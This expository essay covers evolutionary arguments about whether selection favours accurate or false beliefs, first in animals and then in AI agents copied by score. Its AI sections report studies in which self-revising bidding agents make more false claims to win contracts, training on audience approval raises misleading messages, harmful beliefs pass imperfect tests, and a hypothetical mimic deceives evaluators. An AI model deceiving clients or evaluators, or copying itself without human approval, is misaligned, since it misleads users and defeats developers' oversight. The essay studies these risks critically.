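In natural selection, an organism's payoff is its fitness, roughly the number of its surviving offspring. Beliefs affect fitness only through what the organism does, including what it communicates to others. Many vision scientists assume that animals with more accurate perception survive better, and that perception therefore becomes more accurate as it evolves. The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues instead that our senses evolved to guide useful action, and that they hide the real structure of the world much as icons on a screen hide a computer's circuits.

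### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a paper that Hoffman co-wrote, put the argument into mathematics. In their game, two animals take turns choosing among territories. Each animal gets a sensory signal from every territory. It knows how common each kind of territory is and how much fitness each provides, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each kind after a given signal. The game compares two ways of using these probabilities:

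- A "Truth" animal works out the most probable kind of territory behind each signal, and picks the signal whose most probable kind has the highest fitness.
- A "Fitness-only" animal averages the fitness of all the kinds, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

In one of their examples, an animal chooses between two foods that give off different signals, here called red and green. There are three kinds of food:

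| Kind of food | Fitness | Probability if the signal is red | Probability if the signal is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| B | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| C | 3 | 23% | 60% |
| Average fitness | | 5.0 | 6.6 |

The Truth animal judges that the red food is B and the green food is C, so it chooses red and gets 5.0 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses green and gets 6.6 on average, because green food is more likely than red to be A, which is very nourishing.

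According to the theorem, with n possible signals and with fitness values and starting probabilities drawn at random, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is 78% for ten signals and 98% for a hundred. By definition, no choice has a higher expected fitness than the Fitness-only animal's first choice, so Truth can at best tie when it chooses first. The formula assumes that the two animals' choices are unrelated when counting how often they would have the same favourite. Both use the same probabilities and fitness values, so they should agree more often than the formula assumes. If each signal could come from only one kind of territory, they would always agree.

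The names of the strategies are also misleading. Both animals start from the same accurate probabilities, but the Fitness-only animal uses all of them while the Truth animal uses only the largest. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect animals with wrong probabilities to win.

### Which differences an animal needs to see

Hoffman's group has a second argument, about animals that can tell only a few things apart. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog sees pools in just two colours, it does best when one colour marks the pools that are good for eggs and the other marks those that are too fresh or too salty. Hoffman calls this kind of perception an interface. Veridical perception would keep the pools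 in order of saltiness, so that every pool of one colour was saltier than every pool of the other.

The frog may also eat larvae that live in fresh water, and then it needs to tell fresh pools from salty ones. Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 animals that saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as one of two colours. Each animal knew its current task and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff. Animals had offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and mutations occasionally changed which colour they saw for a quantity. With one task, the most common kind of perception after 1,500 generations was veridical in 8% of simulations. This share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

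The result depends on perception staying the same when the animal's goal changes. Visual illusions give this some support, since two equal lines can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, but Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial. Their standard for veridical perception is also low. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the animals only split the 11 quantities into the lowest five or six and the rest. Keeping the quantities in order was useful because payoffs in the simulation changed smoothly from one quantity to the next. It would have had no obvious advantage if payoffs had varied at random.

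Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, proved a more general result, measuring perception by how well an animal can estimate payoffs from what it sees. Suppose the freshest and the saltiest pools each make up 10% of all pools. Both are worth 0 for laying eggs, but for feeding the fresh ones are worth 10 and the salty ones 0. Failing to tell them apart adds 2.5 to the frog's average squared error if half of its visits are for feeding, and nothing if it only lays eggs. Selection therefore preserves the distinctions that matter for some task, as far as the animal's capacity allows, while others can disappear.

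Accurate perception can also help when an animal has to combine two clues. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, modelled a beetle that chooses trees by smell and by whether the bark is dark or light. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best strength of smell is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. A beetle that perceives the order of smell strengths correctly can look for weak smells on dark trees and strong ones on light trees, and scores 0.66 on average. The best interface strategy that Martínez considered scores 0.44, but it ranks smells the same way for both bark colours, so part of the difference comes simply from using bark colour. The advantage disappears once the two best strengths are within about 0.15 of each other.

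Perception that carries more information about the world can be less useful. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, listed every way of perceiving a world with four equally likely states. If the task is to tell the first two states from the last two, perception that makes only this distinction allows perfect accuracy. Perception with three categories can contain more information but allow only 75% accuracy, if it confuses a state from the first pair with one from the second. Adding distinctions while keeping the existing ones raised the best possible accuracy in 90 of 135 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other 45. Adding distinctions this way is a disadvantage only if it uses resources such as energy or time.

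### Snakes and false alarms

False beliefs might also evolve because some mistakes do more harm than others. According to error management theory, which *Cues derived from facial appearance in security-related contexts* credits to Haselton, Buss and Nettle, minds evolved to make the least harmful errors.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Fleeing lowers its fitness by 1 unit, and staying lowers it by 100 units if there is a snake. If the chance of a snake is p, staying lowers its fitness by 100p units on average, so the animal should flee whenever p is above 1%. If p is 5%, it will flee from 19 harmless rustles for every snake, on average. An animal that flees this often may look paranoid, but it can still be exactly right about the chance of a snake.

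Four animals show when a false belief would help. Two of them weigh the costs, and two can flee only if they believe a snake is more likely than not:

| Belief | Flees if it believes the chance is above | Average cost at a true chance of 0.5% | Average cost at a true chance of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten times the true chance | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
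| 99 times the true odds | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

An accurate animal that weighs the consequences of its actions does as well as any other. The paranoid animal in the second row matches it at 5% but wastes effort at 0.5%. False belief helps only in the last two rows, where a fixed rule links belief to action and ignores the consequences. The accurate animal in the third row resembles the Truth animal because both act only on the most likely possibility.

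Some animals may have such constraints, because weighing consequences takes time and brain tissue. But if mutations can change the point at which an animal flees as easily as they change its beliefs, there is no reason for its beliefs to become distorted. Distorted beliefs can also spoil other decisions. If the animal in the last row also hunted snakes, it would waste time searching for snakes that were not there.

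### Overconfidence

The biologist Dominic Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler made a similar argument for overconfidence in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), an early version of a paper they published in *Nature* in 2011. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger gets the resource. Each individual misjudges the other's strength by a random amount, and claims the resource only if it believes it is stronger. Without these misjudgements, they would never fight, because the weaker individual would always give way.

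With normally distributed errors, individuals evolve to overestimate their own strength if r/c is above about 0.7 and to underestimate it if r/c is below that. Unbiased self-assessment is stable only at that threshold.

Overconfidence can be an advantage because rivals sometimes back down. Suppose a resource is worth 2, a fight does 1 unit of harm, the rival claims the resource half the time, and an individual would win 30% of fights. Claiming the resource then yields 2 when the rival backs down and an average of 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4 when they fight, for an overall average of 0.8. An overconfident individual would claim it, but one that correctly believed it was probably weaker would not. If a fight does 5 units of harm instead, claiming loses 1.2 on average, so underconfidence is safer.

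As with the snake, this argument depends on the rule for acting. An individual with accurate beliefs could calculate that claiming earns 0.8, and claim without overrating itself. In 2013, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues made this objection to evolutionary explanations of bias. It also applies to other models. In the simulation in *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, selection favoured animals that overestimated the value of food, but the paper acknowledges that this may be only because they were readier to fight. Overconfident states also came to predominate in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a simulation of war. These models are better evidence that selection favours bold behaviour than that it favours false beliefs.

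### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation that avoids this objection. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that if animals evolve to detect lies, others should evolve to deceive themselves, so that they don't show signs of knowingly lying. An accurate believer cannot get the same advantage by weighing costs more carefully, because others react to signs of what it believes.

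For example, suppose someone gains 10 points if a rival believes she is strong. The rival believes her 50% of the time if she knows she is exaggerating, and 80% of the time if she is sincere. Believing her own exaggeration therefore raises her expected gain from 5 points to 8, so she benefits from being honest but inaccurate as long as the resulting bad decisions lose her fewer than 3 points. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation in which overconfidence and bluffing evolved together. Bluffing usually reached higher levels but was less resistant to punishment.

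The evidence for Trivers's idea is mixed. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of laboratory studies found that people told lies from truths only about 54% of the time, which suggests that conscious liars have little to fear. Von Hippel and Trivers replied in 2011 that most such studies involve strangers and low stakes. Schwardmann and van der Weele reported more direct support from a 2019 experiment. People who learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test became more overconfident about their performance, and greater confidence made them more persuasive.

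McKay and Dennett surveyed false beliefs more broadly in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They set aside beliefs that result from a malfunction, such as delusions after brain damage, and those that are by-products of a system that usually works. Errors in animals can be by-products too. Males of one Australian beetle try to mate with beer bottles, as Martínez recounts, probably because the brown glass resembles the females' wing cases. McKay and Dennett then asked which false beliefs might themselves raise fitness. They doubted that cases like the snake example qualify, since caution does not require a false belief. Of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions met their criteria. These are flattering beliefs about one's own abilities and prospects, or about one's partner and children. They may improve health and encourage people to persist or to care for their families. However,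 much of the evidence is correlational, and good health may also make people optimistic.

False beliefs might also support cooperation. In a model from *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), agents that misperceive their payoffs can come to cooperate because they think cooperating is in their interest. An agent that began to see its payoffs accurately could do better in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

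### What keeps signals honest

Animals that know the truth may still gain by misleading others. Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1975 that signals can stay honest if they handicap the signaller, and Alan Grafen modelled the idea mathematically in 1990. Suppose a male's display adds 10 units to his fitness by attracting a mate. If the effort of displaying takes away 4 units from a strong male and 12 from a weak one, only strong males benefit overall, so females can trust the signal.

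A signal can stay honest even if it takes little effort to produce, as long as lying would harm the signaller. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed this in 2001 for signals that others can check and punish if false. Harris's sparrows show their status by the dark feathers on their heads and throats. When Sievert Rohwer dyed low-ranking birds to look dominant, the dominant birds attacked them. Other signals are physically hard to fake. A small toad cannot easily produce the deep croak of a large one, and in experiments by Davies and Halliday in 1978, deeper croaks deterred rivals.

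Some deception persists because checking is also risky. Suppose an animal that defies a threat gains 9 units if the threat is a bluff and loses 1 if it is real. It does better by defying threats only if more than 10% of them are bluffs. When bluffs are rarer than that, rivals give way, so bluffing benefits the bluffer and spreads. When bluffs are more common, rivals defy threats, and bluffing declines if being caught does bluffers enough harm. The share of bluffs therefore tends towards 10%, and most threats remain true. If an animal would instead lose 81 units by defying a real threat, up to 90% of threats could be bluffs.

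Animals may keep responding to alarm calls even when most of the calls are false. If ignoring a real predator is 100 times as harmful as fleeing, an animal should flee even when only 2% of calls are true. Fork-tailed drongos, which are African birds, steal food by giving false alarms that make other animals flee and drop it. Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos often switch to a different species' alarm call after a false alarm fails, which helps them keep deceiving the same victims.

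### What information is worth to a growing lineage

Accurate beliefs directly benefit a lineage when all its members face the same uncertain conditions. According to *Redefining Fitness* (2025), Motoo Kimura observed in the 1960s that natural selection accumulates genetic information. In 2004, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed how to measure the value of information to a lineage, using the same logarithmic growth rate that a Kelly bettor maximises.

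A hypothetical plant has seeds that can develop for either wet or dry years, which are equally common. Each seed that matches the weather leaves four offspring, and the others leave none. Without a clue about the weather, the lineage does best if half its seeds develop each way, so that it doubles every year. With a perfect clue, every seed matches and the lineage quadruples every year.

If the clue is right 80% of the time, the lineage grows fastest in the long run by having 80% of its seeds follow it. It then multiplies by 3.2 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones, which is equivalent to steady growth by a factor of about 2.43. The gain in log growth over a lineage without the clue is

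ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.193 a year.

This is exactly the mutual information between the clue and the weather, or how much the clue reduces uncertainty about the weather on average. Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that the fitness value of a clue can never exceed its mutual information. The value can be much lower. If mismatched seeds left three offspring instead of none, a perfect clue would raise yearly growth only from 3.5 to 4.

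A lineage that treats the same clue as 95% reliable grows by a factor of only 2.11 a year. Its logarithmic growth rate is lower by 0.140 a year, which is the relative entropy between the true and assumed reliability. If the clue is right in exactly 40 of 50 years, a lineage that judges the clue correctly ends up about 1,100 times as large as this one. If every seed follows the clue, the lineage dies out the first time the clue is wrong.

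This penalty for overconfidence arises because all the seeds face the same weather. If each seed had its own clue and its own independent conditions, about 80% of the clues would be right every year. A large lineage would then grow fastest, by a factor of about 3.2 a year, if every seed followed its clue. A lineage that believed the clues were 95% reliable would also follow every clue, so selection would not penalise its error.

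## What copying successful AI agents selects for

Developers can copy an AI agent by duplicating its weights or the written instructions it works from. An agent's payoff is the score or income that developers use to decide which agents to copy.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of copying into a training method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Developers train several networks in parallel with different hyperparameters (settings such as the speed of learning) and score every network at intervals. In one version, they replace each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, multiply each of the copy's hyperparameters by 1.2 or 0.8, and continue training. In a population of 40 networks learning tasks in a three-dimensional virtual world, copying raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106%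 of human performance.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) also applied the method to language models, using reasoning problems and tasks that require software tools. It produced stronger agents than training groups of models independently with the same amount of computing power.

Copying by rank can spread a tiny advantage quickly. If one network out of 40 always scores slightly higher than the others, and so do its copies, its lineage doubles each round on average until it fills the top eight places. It then gains eight members a round, taking over the population after about seven rounds in all. Under replicator dynamics, a lineage with a 1% higher payoff would need about 370 rounds to reach even half the population.

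Copying successful agents can also favor luck, as contests that reward only the top forecaster do. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as a benefit in their games, because a network that happens to find a good strategy can pass it on. But a forecaster's lucky guess gives others no useful strategy to copy. Another version of the method reduces the role of luck by comparing two networks' last ten scores and copying the better one only if a statistical test finds a clear difference.

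The score used to select agents can differ from the quantity that ordinary training improves. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation models by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that training usually cannot target directly. A developer could also add an honesty test to the score. Without one, selection changes honesty only insofar as honesty is connected to what the score measures.

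### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation that describes this connection. Let zᵢ be agent i's honesty, wᵢ its payoff and w̄ the average payoff, and suppose that each agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff. Then

change in average honesty = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (wᵢ / w̄) · Δzᵢ.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of payoff and honesty, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if honest agents tend to earn more. Δzᵢ is the difference between agent i's honesty and that of its copies. The second term is zero if copies are exact, as *The Price equation program* (2018) explains.

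Suppose again that 60% of agents report honestly and earn 2 each, while 40% exaggerate and earn 3 each. If honesty counts as 1 and exaggeration as 0, the covariance between honesty and payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 2.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. Dividing by the average payoff of 2.4 gives −0.10, so the honest share falls from 60% to 50%, as it does under replicator dynamics.

Honesty can decline even if it has no effect on payoff. Suppose a company rewards agents only for being brief. Half of them give short answers and earn 3 each, and half give long answers and earn 2. Admitting doubt takes extra words, so only 40% of the brief agents are honest about their uncertainty, compared with 80% of the others. After one round of copying in proportion to earnings, brief agents make up 60% of the population, and the share of honest agents has fallen from 60% to 56%.

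*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the covariance does not show causation, since a third factor may affect both the trait and the payoff. The covariance also changes as the population does. In the example, honesty stops falling at 40%, once only brief agents remain. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) therefore notes that the equation in its most abstract form does not contain enough information to predict many rounds of selection.

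The second term can work against selection. If the company rewrites each copy's instructions and makes one in ten dishonest copies honest, average honesty rises by 4.4 points, more than the 4 points that selection removed. Changes during copying can also lower payoffs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows with this equation that average payoff must keep rising if copies are exact, but may not if they often differ from the original.

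### A market for arithmetic answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to agents' accuracy when a market rewards something other than accuracy. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

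One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token the agent wrote, where a token is a word or part of one. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. To do so, they picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and asked the model to rewrite its instructions "with variation". In a third condition, without payments, they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

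| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there penalised it directly. The model is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, and the steps cost money. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and tokens per answer correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 even without selection, so it comes from the model rather than the market.

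The instructions changed accordingly. Late in the first market, they included "Double-check your calculations", while in the second they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to cut corners. The survivors happened to have instructions that suited the payment rule, like the drivers in Alchian's example who happened to be on the right road.

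The survivors in the second market were unprofitable on average. An agent that uses 160 tokens loses 60 units a round, compared with the 209 units an average agent lost at the start. In the first market, agents needed 80% accuracy to break even, and their final average of 94% earned them 70 units a round.

The condition without selection helps separate the effect of the market from that of rewriting. Accuracy rose by 29 points in that condition. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tends to add helpful detail when it rewrites instructions. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in this condition, and significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens. Selection therefore explains the collapse in the market that charged for tokens, while rewriting may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. Rewriting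 probably added less than 29 points there, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and so rewrote far fewer instructions.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, that had no such comparison. Populations of language models played a giving game, and the top half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o, but the way new agents wrote their strategies, rather than selection, may have caused these changes.

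The arithmetic experiment used one model and one kind of task. It measured accuracy rather than honesty, and an agent that submits a hurried guess may not be lying. None of its markets both charged for tokens and fined errors. The final averages suggest that in such a market, careful agents would have used 283 more tokens per answer than terse ones, but their error rate would have been 84 percentage points lower. A fine of more than about 340 units per error would then have made the careful agents more profitable, but errors can be fined only if somebody checks the answers.

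### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) studied agents that compete for contracts and revise their own instructions. In each of its 50 scenarios, two bidders try to persuade a client. In one, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both limits. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compared the bidders' statements with the facts.

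After a session, one of the bidders reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. When the instructions allowed deception, the revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%. The share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 70% to 82%, but the number of distinct false claims per session hardly changed, from 3.88 to 3.82. When the instructions did not mention deception, its win rate rose from 8% to 44% and its share of deceptive turns from 52% to 68%. All six models in the experiment won more often and deceived in more of their turns after the revision.

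This does not prove that deception caused the wins. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, some agents received advice to revise their strategy without lying. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract while making false claims in only about 40% of its turns. But it also made more false claims in total, so it was still far from honest. When agents used a strategy from one scenario in nine others, those advised to deceive did better. Qwen won all nine contracts with deceptive advice and, on average, two thirds of them with honest advice.

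The starting win rates are also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so if the six models were bidding against each other, their average win rates as first and second bidder should add up to 100%. Before any revision, those averages were only about 7% and 3%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary game theory means that once nearly everyone uses it, a small group using a different strategy cannot spread. Their experiment did not test this, because each agent revised its instructions once and none copied another. A test would have required adding a few honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones and copying the winners. Only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, so the experiment also does not show how that bidder would do against rivals that had learned the same tricks.

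Clients could reverse dishonest bidders' advantage by checking bids. Suppose an honest bidder wins 30% of contracts and a dishonest one wins 60%, and the client cancels a contract without payment if a check reveals a lie. If the client checks half of the winning bids, each bidder is paid for 30% of contracts. With more checks, or a fine for lying, honest bidders would earn more, and copying would favour them.

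### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Training can also reinforce whatever wins over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them without seeing the facts behind them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the simulated people's reasons.

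The second method gave these results, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
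| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story said at least 78. Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

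El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which make the effects sound larger. The 188.6% increase they report in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. They also report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

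Winning may not be the only reason for the changes. With the first method, Qwen's sales pitches became no more successful, but the share that misrepresented a product still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or from about 9 to 15 of 1,024 pitches. These experiments compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from training itself, as random replacement did in the arithmetic experiment.

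### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

Developers usually test models before they copy or release them, but the tests are imperfect. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of models that each hold a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test score and a true value, which is negative if the belief does harm. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, though no model in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

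Suppose both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of r. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(r) / (2π).

This is 25% if the test is uninformative (r = 0), about 17% if r is 0.5, and about 10% if r is 0.8. The formula has a geometric explanation. If one plots the beliefs on a plane and rescales it so that every direction from the centre is equally likely, the deceptive ones fill a wedge that covers 90 of the 360 degrees at r = 0 and about 37 at r = 0.8.

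Selecting beliefs by test score removes those that score badly, so deceptive beliefs can become a larger share of those that remain. In the simulation, deceptive beliefs grew from 25% to 34.7% of all beliefs when the test was uninformative and disappeared when it was perfect. For r = 0.8, removing every belief with a negative score would raise the deceptive share from 10% to 20%.

Keeping only the highest scores should help when the test is informative. At r = 0.8, a belief that scores one standard deviation above average has a 9% chance of being harmful, and one that scores two above has a 0.4% chance. But in the simulation, the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% however strong the selection was. Each model held a mixture of beliefs, and without mutation, selection could only spread mixtures that existed at the start.

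The results were worse when some harmful beliefs scored as well as good ones. Eicher divided beliefs into three groups: good ones with high scores, harmful ones with equally high scores, and nearly neutral ones with low scores. When the harmful group started at 10% of beliefs, 31.8% of beliefs ended up deceptive. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the increase, because the second also counts harmful beliefs from the other two groups. When the harmful group started at 30%, the models' average true value fell to about zero.

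With mutation, strong selection raised test scores from 0.70 to 0.96 but did not make the models' true value positive. Eicher then tried several remedies. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Gradually making the test more informative reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, which developers may dislike. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulated beliefs are just pairs of numbers, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about real models.

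### Competition between providers

Competition can also help users if AI providers are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants to sell its own drugs.

Suppose drug A is worth 0.8 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5. The maker of A values a prescription for A at 1.0 and one for B at 0.3, while the maker of B values them at 0.6 and 0.7. The two companies' values average to 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as the doctor's. If both companies' models recommend B, the maker of A can gain by releasing a model that honestly recommends A. The doctor will switch to that model, and the company's payoff will rise from 0.3 to 1.0.

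The general condition requires some weighted average of the providers' preferences, plus a constant, to match the user's preferences to within ε for every possible action and outcome. No single provider has to share the user's aims. Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a user who picks the one model that benefits her most does at most 2ε worse in equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned model. If her benefit ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

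For ε = 0, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user did worse in equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could release such a model, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider gains by changing its model, so the change would not raise any provider's payoff or the weighted average of their payoffs. But that average matches the user's benefit, which would rise.

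A bias that all providers share would violate the condition. If every drug company earned more whenever doctors prescribed drugs instead of exercise, no average of the companies' preferences would match the doctor's. The companies might then all recommend drugs for patients who needed exercise, and none would gain by being the first to stop.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can match a person's preferences better than any one of them. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, then under up to 100 rephrasings of it. The best weighted average of the judgements from the rephrased prompts was substantially closer to the original judgements than those from any single rephrasing. They found the same with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls. These results support the condition on the mix of preferences, but the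 tests did not involve real companies competing for users.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows how much each model would really benefit her on average. The audiences in El and Zou's experiment could judge only how appealing a message was, so a provider could win them over with a false claim. Competition is more likely to favour honesty if users can compare results, for example by tracking how patients recover.

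### Does selection favour deceptive AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. He reasoned that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. Companies and armed forces might therefore end up with AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any trait with this effect "selfish", whatever the system intends. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Deception would also count as selfish if it helped a system spread.

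Whether selfish agents spread also depends on their competitors. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, a disaster may destroy everything the players have kept. Qwen3-235B often paid 2 units a round, its fair share, and then nothing in the last round.

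Suppose Qwen does this, paying 18 units in a group where the other five each pay their full share of 20. The pool reaches 118, 2 units short of the target. If the risk of disaster is 90%, Qwen keeps 2.2 units on average and the others keep 2.0 each. If Qwen had paid the last 2 units, everyone would have kept 20. Qwen does better than the rest of its group even though it lost most of its own payoff by paying too little.

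Huynh and colleagues used the models' payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copy those that earn more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, groups then met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, Qwen's groups competed with groups that had met the target. There, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50% and 90% risk, and this model almost always paid exactly its share. The game tests cooperation, not honesty, but a liar who spoils a group's results could gain or lose influence in the same way.

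Pilgrim and colleagues cite several other researchers who dispute how far natural selection applies to AI. In *The selfish machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich discuss the limits of using natural selection to understand advanced AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI capable of evolving could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Boudry responded that such AI is "domesticated, not feral" and not yet a Darwinian threat, and the three replied that the danger is "too grave to be left to intuition".

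Developers can refuse to copy models that lie, much as people made dogs tame by choosing which ones reproduced. But breeders and developers can select only for traits they notice. A developer who looked only at the cost of answers would end up with models like the silent calculators in the arithmetic experiment, and one who relied on an imperfect test would keep harmful models that passed it. A mimic that answers truthfully until an important question comes up would pass even a good test of past behaviour.

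Developers also make only some of the choices. Customers decide which models to pay for, and companies decide which agents' instructions to reuse, often without checking whether the answers are true. The comparison to domestication would be even weaker if AI systems could copy and modify themselves without human approval.

Ramsey and Tao argue in the title of a 2026 paper that "selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". The arithmetic experiment fits that view. Its agents had no aims of their own and did not know they were competing, but nine out of ten of their final answers were wrong in the market that charged for tokens.
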